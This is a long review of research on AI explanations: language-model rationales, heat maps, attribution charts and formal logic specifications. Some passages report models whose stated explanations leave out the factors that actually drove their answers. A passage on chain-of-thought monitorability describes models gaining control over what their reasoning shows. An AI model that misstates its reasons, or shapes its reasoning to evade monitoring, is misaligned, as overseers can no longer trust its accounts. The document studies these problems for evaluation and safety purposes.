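A hint test checks one planted factor, but a question may contain several that matter. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares all the factors that influence a model's answer with those its explanations mention. In the opening example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. The model chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

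To measure this more generally, they have a second language model list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept C on the answer to a question x is then

$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|} \sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{KL}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

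Here c is the concept's original value, ℂ′ is the set of alternative values, and P(Y | x) is how often the model gives each answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how much the answers shift. Matton and colleagues also calculate how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these frequencies and the measured shifts, so it is 1 when the explanations mention concepts exactly in proportion to their effects.

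One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the model has to say who is "generally incompetent".

| | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mention rate | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
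| The activity they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

Both models almost always answered "undetermined", and their explanations attributed this to the question's ambiguity. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both models often picked the man who asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think that safety training made the models cautious when the question mentioned a social group, and that the explanations hid this.

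GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 even though its explanations almost never mention wealth, which substantially affected its answers. With only three concepts, a good match on one can offset a serious omission on another. A user therefore can't tell from the score alone whether she would object to the omitted factor, and Matton and colleagues argue that the pattern of unfaithfulness matters at least as much as the score.

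Across 30 questions about social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, with wide and overlapping margins of error. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were lower, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. One medical question describes a young woman who arrives at hospital after collapsing at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect. These models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because it needs no access to a model's internals and could be applied to almost any system that answers questions in words.

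However, exam questions and planted hints may not resemble ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 in a more general setting. They start from real user conversations instead. One language model looks for unexpected behaviour in another, edits the prompt, and collects new responses to see what changes.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain an animation script. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of a random-number function as 2 to 9, when the function returns 2 to 11. After the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. A reader could hardly have guessed from the wrong answer that the parameter names had caused it. When the researchers applied the method to models that show their reasoning, they found many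 behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from that reasoning.

### Editing the reasoning itself

Other tests change the explanation but not the question. In one test described in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), the model answers a question with its own explanation in the prompt. It then edits as little as possible to make the explanation support a different answer. In a new session, it answers the question again with the edited explanation. If the model switches to the intended answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

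This seems too generous. A model that goes along with any text in its prompt would always pass, even if the original explanation had nothing to do with how the model first reached its answer. The test shows that an explanation can steer the model, but not that the model describes its own reasons accurately.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning and checks whether the rest of the reasoning follows them. Its main claim is that the causal role of the written steps depends on the task's difficulty. If so, a result from one level of difficulty may not hold at another. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) makes this kind of test stricter by designing each intervention to produce a particular answer. Researchers can then check for that answer, which is better evidence than a general drop in performance.

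Even unfaithful reasoning can be useful if it reveals that a model is about to do something harmful. Researchers call this property monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's monitorability is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the trend to continue as models scale. They studied two indirect signs of monitorability, both of which they call imperfect: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. Better base models are better at solving problems without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning can increase control. A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning has less need for the steps it writes, so there is less reason to assume that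 those steps produced the answer.

### Length and stated certainty

Readers can rarely run such tests, so they have to judge an answer by its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 participants answers from three language models, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects.

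With the models' default explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure was AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely mistakes that readers did not get from the text.

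A second experiment varied the certainty and length of the explanations. They opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and were long, short or reduced to that opening statement. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34, while the statement alone was about nine words.

People's confidence rose with stated certainty, as one would hope. It also rose with length, but explanations of about a hundred words on subjects such as physics or law did not help people recognise correct answers. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of certainty, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference between the two.

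The long explanations may have persuaded people because they had more words or because they gave more reasons, and it isn't foolish to think that someone who can give several reasons is more likely to be right. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because the long and short texts didn't contain the same information. Testing a version that padded the short explanations with repetition would help to separate them.

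Steyvers and colleagues also analysed only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example where an answer with a low internal probability came with "I am not sure". In this subset, people's confidence tracked the models' accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also chose an answer themselves, their choices did not become more accurate, because participants who doubted the model often lacked the knowledge to choose a better answer. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model answers they rejected.

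Neither experiment varied fluency independently. All the explanations came from language models that write smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so fluency could have raised confidence in every condition without showing up in the comparisons. Good prose used to be modest evidence that a writer had taken care, but it is much weaker now that a program can produce it for any answer.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found overconfidence in a different task, judging whether claims were true. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's average confidence was above 0.6 even when their judgments were wrong. However, those who read a model's explanation were less confident than those who read retrieved source material, whether they were right or wrong. Model-written text is therefore not always the most persuasive. Confidence also isn't the same as reliance, although doctors,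 too, can rely too heavily on written explanations.

### Reading compared with asking

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers could not ask the model anything. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023) compared written explanations with more interactive ones. The explanations were of the AMS algorithm, which Austria's public employment agency planned to use to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, saw a flow chart that followed a fictional job-seeker through the process. One group read comments added to the chart, another heard the researcher explain it and could interrupt with questions, and the third clicked buttons on the chart to reveal descriptions.

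Participants then assessed example cases and explained the algorithm in their own words. The researchers concluded from the interviews that the text group had "more and deeper barriers" to understanding, such as forgetting the explanation or being unable to apply it. A car mechanic in that group said he found it easier when someone explained things, because he could "ask until I get it". Of the 20 people in the other two groups, only one would have preferred a text.

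This doesn't show that text is a worse mode than others, because all three groups had the same chart and received the same additional information in words. The groups differed in whether the words arrived all at once and whether people could control or question them. The text group's trouble may therefore come from having to take in a lot of prose at once, which a designer can fix without giving up text.

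The groups also differed in age and employment. According to the participant table in Schmude and colleagues, the median age was 29 in the text group and over 50 in the dialogue group, and three people in the dialogue group but none in the text group were looking for work. These differences may partly explain why people in the dialogue group expressed more empathy and reflected more on themselves, because the researchers also found that job-seekers tended to respond with empathy. Age and employment are less likely to explain the text group's difficulties, since most of its members were young and had university degrees.

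The questions people asked in the dialogue group show what a fixed text tends to miss. Some people only wanted to confirm a fact already in the chart, such as whether studying had the largest effect on the score. A designer can anticipate these questions and add a sentence to answer them. Others asked whether women automatically got fewer points, and where discrimination begins and ends. These questions depend on who is asking, and a system that answers them with a language model has to produce new reasons on the spot, which may not be faithful.

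## Visual explanations: heat maps, charts and what people read from them

A written explanation can cite a reason that the model never used. Visual explanations are usually less prone to this, because a program computes them from the model. A heat map colours the parts of an image that raised the score for an answer, and an attribution chart shows each feature's contribution as a bar or dot. But readers often find it difficult to work out what the colours and bars mean.

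### How Grad-CAM produces a heat map

Most research on heat maps uses a method called Grad-CAM. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found Grad-CAM in 57.4% of them. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced it for convolutional neural networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer produces a set of feature maps, small grids whose cells have high values where some visual pattern appears. Grad-CAM uses the last of these layers, where the patterns are complex enough to match parts of objects and the grids still record where things are. It has six steps:

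1. Choose a class, such as "cat", and take the network's score for it.
2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to each cell of each feature map, which is how fast the score would change if the cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients within each feature map to get one weight per map.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results cell by cell.
5. Replace negative values with zero.
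6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph and lay it on top as colours.

As formulas, steps 3 to 5 are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

Here y^c is the score for class c, A^k is feature map k, Z is the number of cells in that map, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose a network has two feature maps of four cells each, one for pointed ears and one for leashes. For the class "cat", the gradients in the ear map are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, so its weight is 0.3. In the leash map they are −0.2, −0.1, −0.4 and −0.1, so its weight is −0.2.

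| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear map | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leash map | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Heat map | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The finished heat map is bright in the top left, faint in the top right and blank along the bottom.

Real grids are larger but still coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14 cells. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image produces the smooth outlines, so a neat contour around a small lesion suggests more precision than the method has.

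Many newer image models are transformers, for which Grad-CAM works less well. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) found in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* that researchers most often use attention weights to explain transformers that combine several kinds of data, such as images and text. These weights record how strongly the model links one piece of input to another. Kibria et al. conclude that these methods often miss part of the interaction between the kinds of data.

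### What a heat map leaves out

A heat map is good for showing where something is, how far it extends and how much one area counted compared with another. Describing an irregular patch in words would take a long paragraph.

A heat map is much worse at showing what counts against an answer. In the example above, the leash in the bottom left lowered the score for "cat", but that corner looks the same as the bottom right, which had no evidence either way. Selvaraju and colleagues partly solve this by reversing the sign of the gradients, so that the map shows only the regions that count against the class, which here would be the bottom left. The reader then needs to know which of the two maps shows evidence for the class and which shows evidence against it.

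Missing evidence is even harder to show on a heat map, because there is no region to colour. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) notes that when a network fails to recognise an object, its map usually highlights very little. General properties of a picture, such as contrast or overall colour, also affect the output, but they don't belong to particular pixels.

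A map doesn't show why a region matters either. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM easily finds a cat, but its coarse map leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat". They combined it with a finer-grained method that brought out the stripes. Even then, the viewer has to infer that the pattern of the stripes mattered, rather than, say, their colour. A map also doesn't show how regions combine. If it highlights both ears, either ear might have been enough, or the network might have needed both. A diagram can express this with brackets and arrows, as in the loan example, but a heat map has no symbols for "and", "or" or "not".

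A heat map may not match the network's decision. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat so slightly that people would not notice, and the network then classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the two animals correctly. They see this as evidence that the method is robust. It is also a warning for users, because a map for "boxer" can look convincing even when the network gives that class almost no probability.

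### Reading an attribution chart

In a single-case bar chart like the one for the loan, a bar's side or colour can also show whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction. A waterfall plot adds a running total. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes how each bar starts where the previous one ended, so the bars run from the average prediction to the prediction for this case. If the bank's chart started from the baseline of 0 used earlier, the income bar would run from 0 to 0.5 and the clean-record bar from 0.5 to 1.

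A SHAP "beeswarm" plot covers a whole dataset, with a row for each feature and one dot per case in every row. A dot's horizontal position shows the feature's contribution in that case, and its colour shows the feature's value. Dots pile up and thicken the row where many cases have similar contributions. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, suggest that end users can struggle to combine this information.

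| Chart | Cases | What the reader has to decode | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | One | Feature, contribution | 2 |
| Waterfall plot | One | Feature, contribution, running total | 3 |
| Beeswarm plot | Many | Feature, importance, contribution, feature value, number of cases | 5 |

These counts are approximate and treat the size and direction of a contribution as one variable.

The colours in a beeswarm plot are especially easy to misread. In a waterfall plot, red usually marks a contribution that raises the prediction and blue one that lowers it. *InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises beeswarm plots for using the same two colours to show feature values, with red for high and blue for low. Suppose a bank's plot of loan approval predictions has a row for the number of past defaults. The red dots would be on the left, because many defaults make approval less likely, but someone used to waterfall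 plots could easily think that red meant approval was more likely. *InstaSHAP* suggests removing the colour or, better, drawing a separate curve for each feature that shows how its contribution changes with its value.

### What people misread

Truss and colleagues cite research in which users misjudged the size of contributions, confused explanations of one case with explanations of the whole model, and generalised too far from complex charts. In one study they cite, people with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations.

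Even people with expertise in machine learning can struggle with visual explanations. The participants in a study for *FINCH* (2025), a tool that visualises how features interact, were all highly experienced in the field. One of them mistakenly thought the display of uncertainty referred to the model's prediction. All of them struggled with the chart of interaction effects, and only three eventually felt that they understood it. This is discouraging for the loan example, where a bar chart must show interactions to distinguish the AND rule from the OR rule.

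Experts in other fields have trouble too. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts to assess explanations against the European Union's data protection law. Participants found the SHAP plot's design confusing, and one wrote, "I usually understand more written text better than plots and schedules". *Intelligent systems in healthcare* (Cálem, Moreira and Jorge, 2024) surveyed 42 explanation interfaces for medicine and reported that users unfamiliar with machine learning commonly misunderstood feature attributions.

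These findings give little guidance on which chart to use. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) compared six visualisations by showing 438 people, mostly non-experts, the same seven loan decisions. Each person saw only one kind of chart, and the researchers kept the order and size of the features' contributions the same across charts as far as they could. They asked participants what the model had decided, which feature mattered most and which features pushed the decision towards yes or no.

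| Visualisation | What it shows | Average comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars in two directions, a feature table and the predicted probabilities | 41.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Stacked bars leading to the prediction | 39.7 |
| SHAP force | The same contributions in a single long bar | 38.7 |
| ELI5 | A coloured table of contributions | 36.3 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | How the output would change if one feature changed | 23.9 |
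| Anchors | A rule, mostly in words, with examples | 23.0 |

People understood the model better when the chart displayed the size and direction of each contribution than when they had to infer them. However, the questions covered only size and direction. A ceteris-paribus profile lets a customer see how a higher level of education would have affected her application, which the questions did not test. Its low score shows that it is a poor way to present contributions, but it may still be a good way to answer what-if questions.

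People also judged their own understanding poorly. The correlation between how well they thought they understood and how well they did was only 0.33. Better understanding went with slightly lower trust (a correlation of −0.28), apparently because it helped people notice that the model was biased in favour of men. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers made the bias less noticeable in the chart, and trust rose a little although the model was just as biased. A bank that chose its charts by customer trust might therefore choose one that hides the model's bias.

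### Predicting a model from its heat maps

If a heat map explains a network, people who have seen several should get better at predicting what the network will do. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* tested this by asking people whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 new images. For each image, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results, and some also saw heat maps of those examples.

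Participants with heat maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Across all groups, people were right about 79.4% of the cases where the network correctly found the animal, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. They expected the network to be correct far more often than it was.

The maps did change what people paid attention to. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Among those who saw maps, 83.9% of the listed features were things a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% among those who didn't. This focus may have helped with some images, but it would also draw attention away from lighting or contrast when those caused the error.

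A more recent user study in *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which proposes another kind of saliency map, mostly tests whether people can recognise an object from parts of an image. Its 43 participants saw only the parts that an explanation had marked as important and guessed what the object was. With Grad-CAM they were right 91.7% of the time. These results look much better than the earlier ones, but the task is also much easier than predicting a network's mistakes.

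The same study shows why preferences are a poor substitute for performance. Participants did slightly worse with the *MorphoSHAP* maps, at 89.7%, but chose them as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in only 15.2%. Researchers still rely on ratings. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports ratings from 65 graduate students, who were asked whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it led them to trust the classification. A high trust rating is desirable only if the classification was correct.

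### Finding faults in a model

Heat maps have worked best for finding faults that affect many images. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using pictures from a search engine. It did well on other pictures from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test. Grad-CAM maps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles, and the researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the total number of pictures the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

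This example involved researchers examining their own network, but experiments with other people mostly had similar results. Müller finds the most consistent evidence that saliency maps help in tasks where people look for bugs or biases. The maps made participants more likely to notice that a network relied on something it shouldn't, and less likely to recommend a biased network for sale, though participants did not fully reject the biased networks. Professional developers sometimes stopped searching once they had found an apparent problem in a few examples.

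*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tests heat maps without human participants, using a network with a deliberately planted fault. The network was trained on images with a marker in one corner, and it scored 98% when the marker was present and 63% when it was not. On marked images, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was always in that corner. On clean images, it was still there 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a simpler saliency map. A developer who saw many maps highlight an empty corner would probably suspect a fault, but a user who saw only one might not. The textbook warns that such tools work only if people know to check.

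### Doing a job with a heat map

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results for people who use an AI's advice at work. Factory workers at Siemens inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. All of them saw a picture of a faultless product and the AI's quality score, and half also saw a heat map of the suspected defect. Average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to defective and faultless products, was 88.6% without the map and 96.3% with it. Workers with the map also overruled 96.9% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 86.4% for those without it, and took no longer.

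In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy was again higher with heat maps (83.8%) than without them (79.1%), but the maps did not help radiologists catch the AI's errors. With the maps, radiologists accepted correct advice about 10 percentage points more often and wrong advice about 7 points more often. Much of the gain could come from agreeing more with an AI that scored 82.2% on its own. But deference alone wouldn't have taken the radiologists past the AI's score, so the maps may have helped in other ways too.

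Factory workers can probably check what a heat map highlights more easily than radiologists can. They can compare the highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless product and see that a component is missing, whereas a radiologist looking at a faint shadow has no such reference.

It is also unclear whether the workers benefited from an explanation or just from knowing where to look. The location shown on the heat map is new information to the worker, although Senoner and colleagues say the map adds none from the AI's perspective, since the score is identical. A plain box around the suspected defect might have worked equally well.

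The wider evidence is mixed. Of the 47 studies in Müller's review that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 55.3% reported a benefit, 29.8% a harmful effect and 70.2% no effect on at least one measure or in at least one condition. One study can report all three, and the percentages don't show how large or consistent the effects were. When people classified images with the AI's help, the benefits appeared mostly in cases where the AI was right. In some studies, people copied the AI's mistakes or missed features that the map did not highlight, and in one, medical experts saw disease in normal images.

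All the studies in the review are from 2024 or earlier, and most used networks that are now old. A more recent experiment, in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), added saliency maps to explanations that name concepts in an image. Experts were 81.7% accurate with the maps and 75% accurate without them, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant (p = 0.09).

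### Whether the map looks wrong when the answer is wrong

Hospitals often show heat maps, hoping doctors will notice when the AI has relied on the wrong part of a scan. This works only if wrong answers usually come with odd-looking maps. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether they do for two models, a convolutional network and a transformer, with 303,768 decisions each. The X-rays came from the hospital that supplied the training data and from hospitals elsewhere in the United States and in Vietnam.

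The study measured how concentrated each heat map was on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the colour by its share of the image. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the colour, the score is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and an evenly spread map scores 1. The study then tested whether this score was higher for correct findings than for false alarms, using a scale on which 0.5 is chance. For the convolutional network at the original hospital, the result was 0.484 for the map score and 0.646 for the model's own confidence. Confidence also did better in Vietnam, at 0.685 compared with 0.618 for the map score.

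Adding the map score to an error detector that already used the model's confidence never improved the detector by more than 0.011. In Vietnam it made the convolutional network's detector worse, because the relation between concentrated maps and correct answers had reversed. Chapagai and colleagues explain the overall failure as follows. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and this evidence is in the chest, as it is for a true finding.

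No doctors read the maps in the study, and its measure is crude because a map can be entirely inside the chest and still highlight the wrong part of the lung, which a radiologist might notice. The maps were often not very precise. On findings that radiologists had also marked, the brightest point was inside the correct area in 57.5% of cases for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. A doctor who distrusted every misplaced map would therefore reject many correct answers.

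### Whether a heat map explains anything

If Beyer and colleagues are right that a heat map does not explain a diagnosis, the expert has to supply the explanation, and the map is only evidence for it. The expert's explanation may be wrong, because a doctor who sees colour over a cloudy patch of lung will naturally think of her own reasons for diagnosing pneumonia, whether or not the network used anything similar. Müller reports that when a map highlights informative areas, people tend to infer that the AI is correct. Cálem and colleagues found that medical experts considered heat maps, in particular, uninformative.

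Chapagai and colleagues add a mathematical argument. In some convolutional networks, the last step averages each feature map and adds up the weighted averages to get the class score. For these networks, the full map, before negative values become zero, satisfies

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW(z_c - b_c)$$

Here M_c(u, v) is the map's value in one cell, H and W are the grid's height and width, z_c is the class score and b_c is a constant. The map shows the score spread over the picture. Chapagai and colleagues call this a "spatial rearrangement" of evidence that the score already summarises. The map therefore can't serve as an independent check on the answer.

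An explanation should come from whatever produced the decision, so it doesn't need to be independent of the decision. For these networks, the equation shows that the map meets this requirement. The map also shows where the evidence is, which can differ between two X-rays with the same score. Some other heat maps are less closely linked to their models. Chapagai and colleagues cite earlier tests in which some kinds of map barely changed when researchers randomised the model's weights, although their own Grad-CAM maps did change.

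The other argument for heat maps is that explainability depends on what the particular user can understand. Once the map showed the Siemens workers where to look, they could tell without help that a component was missing, and a sentence might only have slowed them down. If so, it seems arbitrary to deny that the map explained anything to them.

A heat map seems to explain where the evidence was, but it gives only a clue to why that evidence counted. How useful the clue is depends on whether people can check the reason they infer from it. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that their network was using gender, so they changed the training pictures, and accuracy improved. A doctor with one X-ray and one heat map can't run that kind of test.

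## Formal and mathematical explanations: rules, formulas and proofs

A formal explanation can state exactly whether one part of the input was enough on its own or counted only together with another, and a program can check the answer. With a heat map, the reader has to guess this about a highlighted region. Many researchers also call formal explanations easy for people to interpret, but that is a separate claim, and experiments give it little support.

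### A set of facts that guarantees the answer

Researchers call the guaranteeing set in the loan example a sufficient reason, or an abductive explanation. For another example, suppose a train brakes automatically if the driver presses an emergency button, or if the signal is red and the train is going faster than 40 km/h. One day all three conditions hold and the train brakes. The red signal and the speed together are a sufficient reason for the braking.

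For the general definition, write v for the actual input with values v₁ to vₙ, F for the set of all possible inputs, and κ for the function that the system computes. A set S of features is sufficient if

$$\forall x \in F:\ \Bigl(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Bigr) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

In words, every input that agrees with v on the features in S gets the same output as v. S is a sufficient reason if it has this property and no smaller set inside it does.

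A simple deletion algorithm finds one. It starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. At each step it looks for a counterexample, which is an input that agrees with v on the remaining features but gets a different output. If there is none, the feature isn't needed, so the algorithm drops it. Otherwise the feature stays.

| Feature to remove | Features still fixed | Could the train fail to brake? | Decision |
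|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Red signal, speed | No | Remove |
| Red signal | Speed | Yes, at a green signal with the button not pressed | Keep |
| Speed | Red signal | Yes, below 40 km/h with the button not pressed | Keep |

One pass is enough. If the speed alone can't guarantee braking, no smaller set can either, so the algorithm never has to reconsider a feature it kept. But the result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. In reverse order, it drops the speed, then the signal, and ends with the button alone. Both results are sufficient reasons, though only the second has the fewest possible features. An engineer who reads just one of them could easily think it was the complete explanation.

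The algorithm makes one check per feature, and its running time depends on how hard each check is. If 30 yes-or-no features are free to vary, there are more than a billion combinations to rule out. For a decision tree, a program can do this quickly by following the branches that fit the fixed values. For neural networks, no known method is fast in every case, although modern solvers often avoid trying every combination. Finding the set with the fewest features is harder still, and Barceló and colleagues (2020) showed in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that it is computationally hard even for decision trees.

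Unlike a written rationale, a sufficient reason can't cite a fact that the system ignored. It can still be incorrect, for instance if a sensor registered a green signal as red. The guarantee can also be too broad. A medical model's explanation might have to list a patient's sex as well as her pregnancy, only because the model would give a different answer for a pregnant man. Developers can avoid this by excluding impossible inputs from F, but only if they identify all of them.

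### Reading a formula about time

The brake example concerns a single moment, but a robot or a car acts over time, and an explanation of its behaviour may have to describe sequences. Temporal logic adds symbols for this. The best-known version, linear temporal logic (LTL), has four main operators:

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| G(x) | x always holds |
| F(x) | x holds at least once |
| X(x) | x holds in the next state |
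| x U y | y eventually holds, and x holds until then |

Metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic (STL) add clock times and measured quantities such as speed. Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos (2015), in *VISPEC*, give this example, in which the box means the same as G:

$$\Box_{[0,5]}\bigl((speed > 100) \rightarrow \Box_{[0,5]}(rpm > 4000)\bigr)$$

In words, the formula means that at every moment in the first five seconds, if the vehicle speed is over 100, the engine speed must stay over 4,000 for the next five seconds. It is easy to miss that the inner five seconds start at each moment when the car is over 100, so the requirement can last until second ten. It is also easy to miss that a car that never goes over 100 satisfies the formula whatever its engine does.

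Changing the order of two symbols can also change the meaning completely. With a diamond for "at least once", compare these two formulas, also from Hoxha and colleagues:

- ◇[0,30] □[0,10] (speed > 100): at some point in the first 30 seconds, the speed goes over 100 and stays there for ten seconds.
- □[0,30] ◇[0,10] (speed > 100): at every point in the first 30 seconds, the speed will be over 100 at least once in the next ten.

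A car that drives fast for the first ten seconds and then parks satisfies only the first formula, while a car that briefly reaches 110 every eight seconds satisfies only the second. Someone who remembers only "always", "eventually" and "over 100" can't tell which car satisfies which formula.

### Whether people can use the formulas

Researchers have built programs that learn such formulas from a system's behaviour, partly so that people can check what the system will do. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence that people can do this. They found 25 papers that claimed formal specifications in temporal logic were interpretable. Three of these papers cited relevant social science, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

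They then ran their own experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Participants saw a starting position in a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a specification in STL that limited what the blue team could do. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win for blue, whether no plan could meet it, or whether it allowed plans in which blue lost. After learning the notation and doing practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases and earned more for each correct answer.

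The specifications came in three formats: the raw formula, an indented English translation, and a decision tree. They contained 17 to 49 symbols, so they were short compared with what a real robot would need.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average (standard deviation 20 percentage points), compared with the 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

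Many participants tended to judge specifications valid, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A safety check requires searching for losing plans, because a single one makes the specification unsafe.

Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat (a correlation of 0.28 with the score), but it did not help people recognise their own mistakes. Participants who were familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Less experienced participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. The results for the familiar group are uncertain because it had only 13 people. Formal methods researchers also rarely check specifications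 by hand, so their expertise may have been in a different skill.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English version. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols weren't the main obstacle. Even in English, a reader still has to consider every plan that the rules allow. Complexity had no significant effect either, perhaps because even the longest specifications were fairly short.

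Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's accuracy at checking specifications by teaching them. They compared ordinary instruction with active learning, in which people work through the material themselves, and with active learning plus feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, and the three conditions did not differ significantly. The higher figure is encouraging, but people still wrongly approved or rejected about a third of specifications, which is too many for a reliable safety check.

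Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied misconceptions about linear temporal logic (LTL) over two years. They began after two of them attended a talk in which the speaker explained the logic incorrectly and nobody in the audience noticed. They collected typical errors from 90 students, surveyed 57 other students and 29 researchers, and then asked 11 students to think aloud while answering. The think-aloud sessions helped to separate misconceptions from slips.

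Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. They made errors in all three tasks, but mostly when writing formulas. For instance, "x holds after one or more steps" is X(F(x)), whereas F(x) would also allow x to hold immediately. Siu and colleagues reported that participants tended to do well at translating formulas into English. They also reanalysed the sequence data and found that these participants judged single sequences more accurately than participants in Siu and colleagues' own study judged whole specifications. This may be partly because the sequence task was easier, with two possible answers instead of three, and because everyone who did it had studied LTL.

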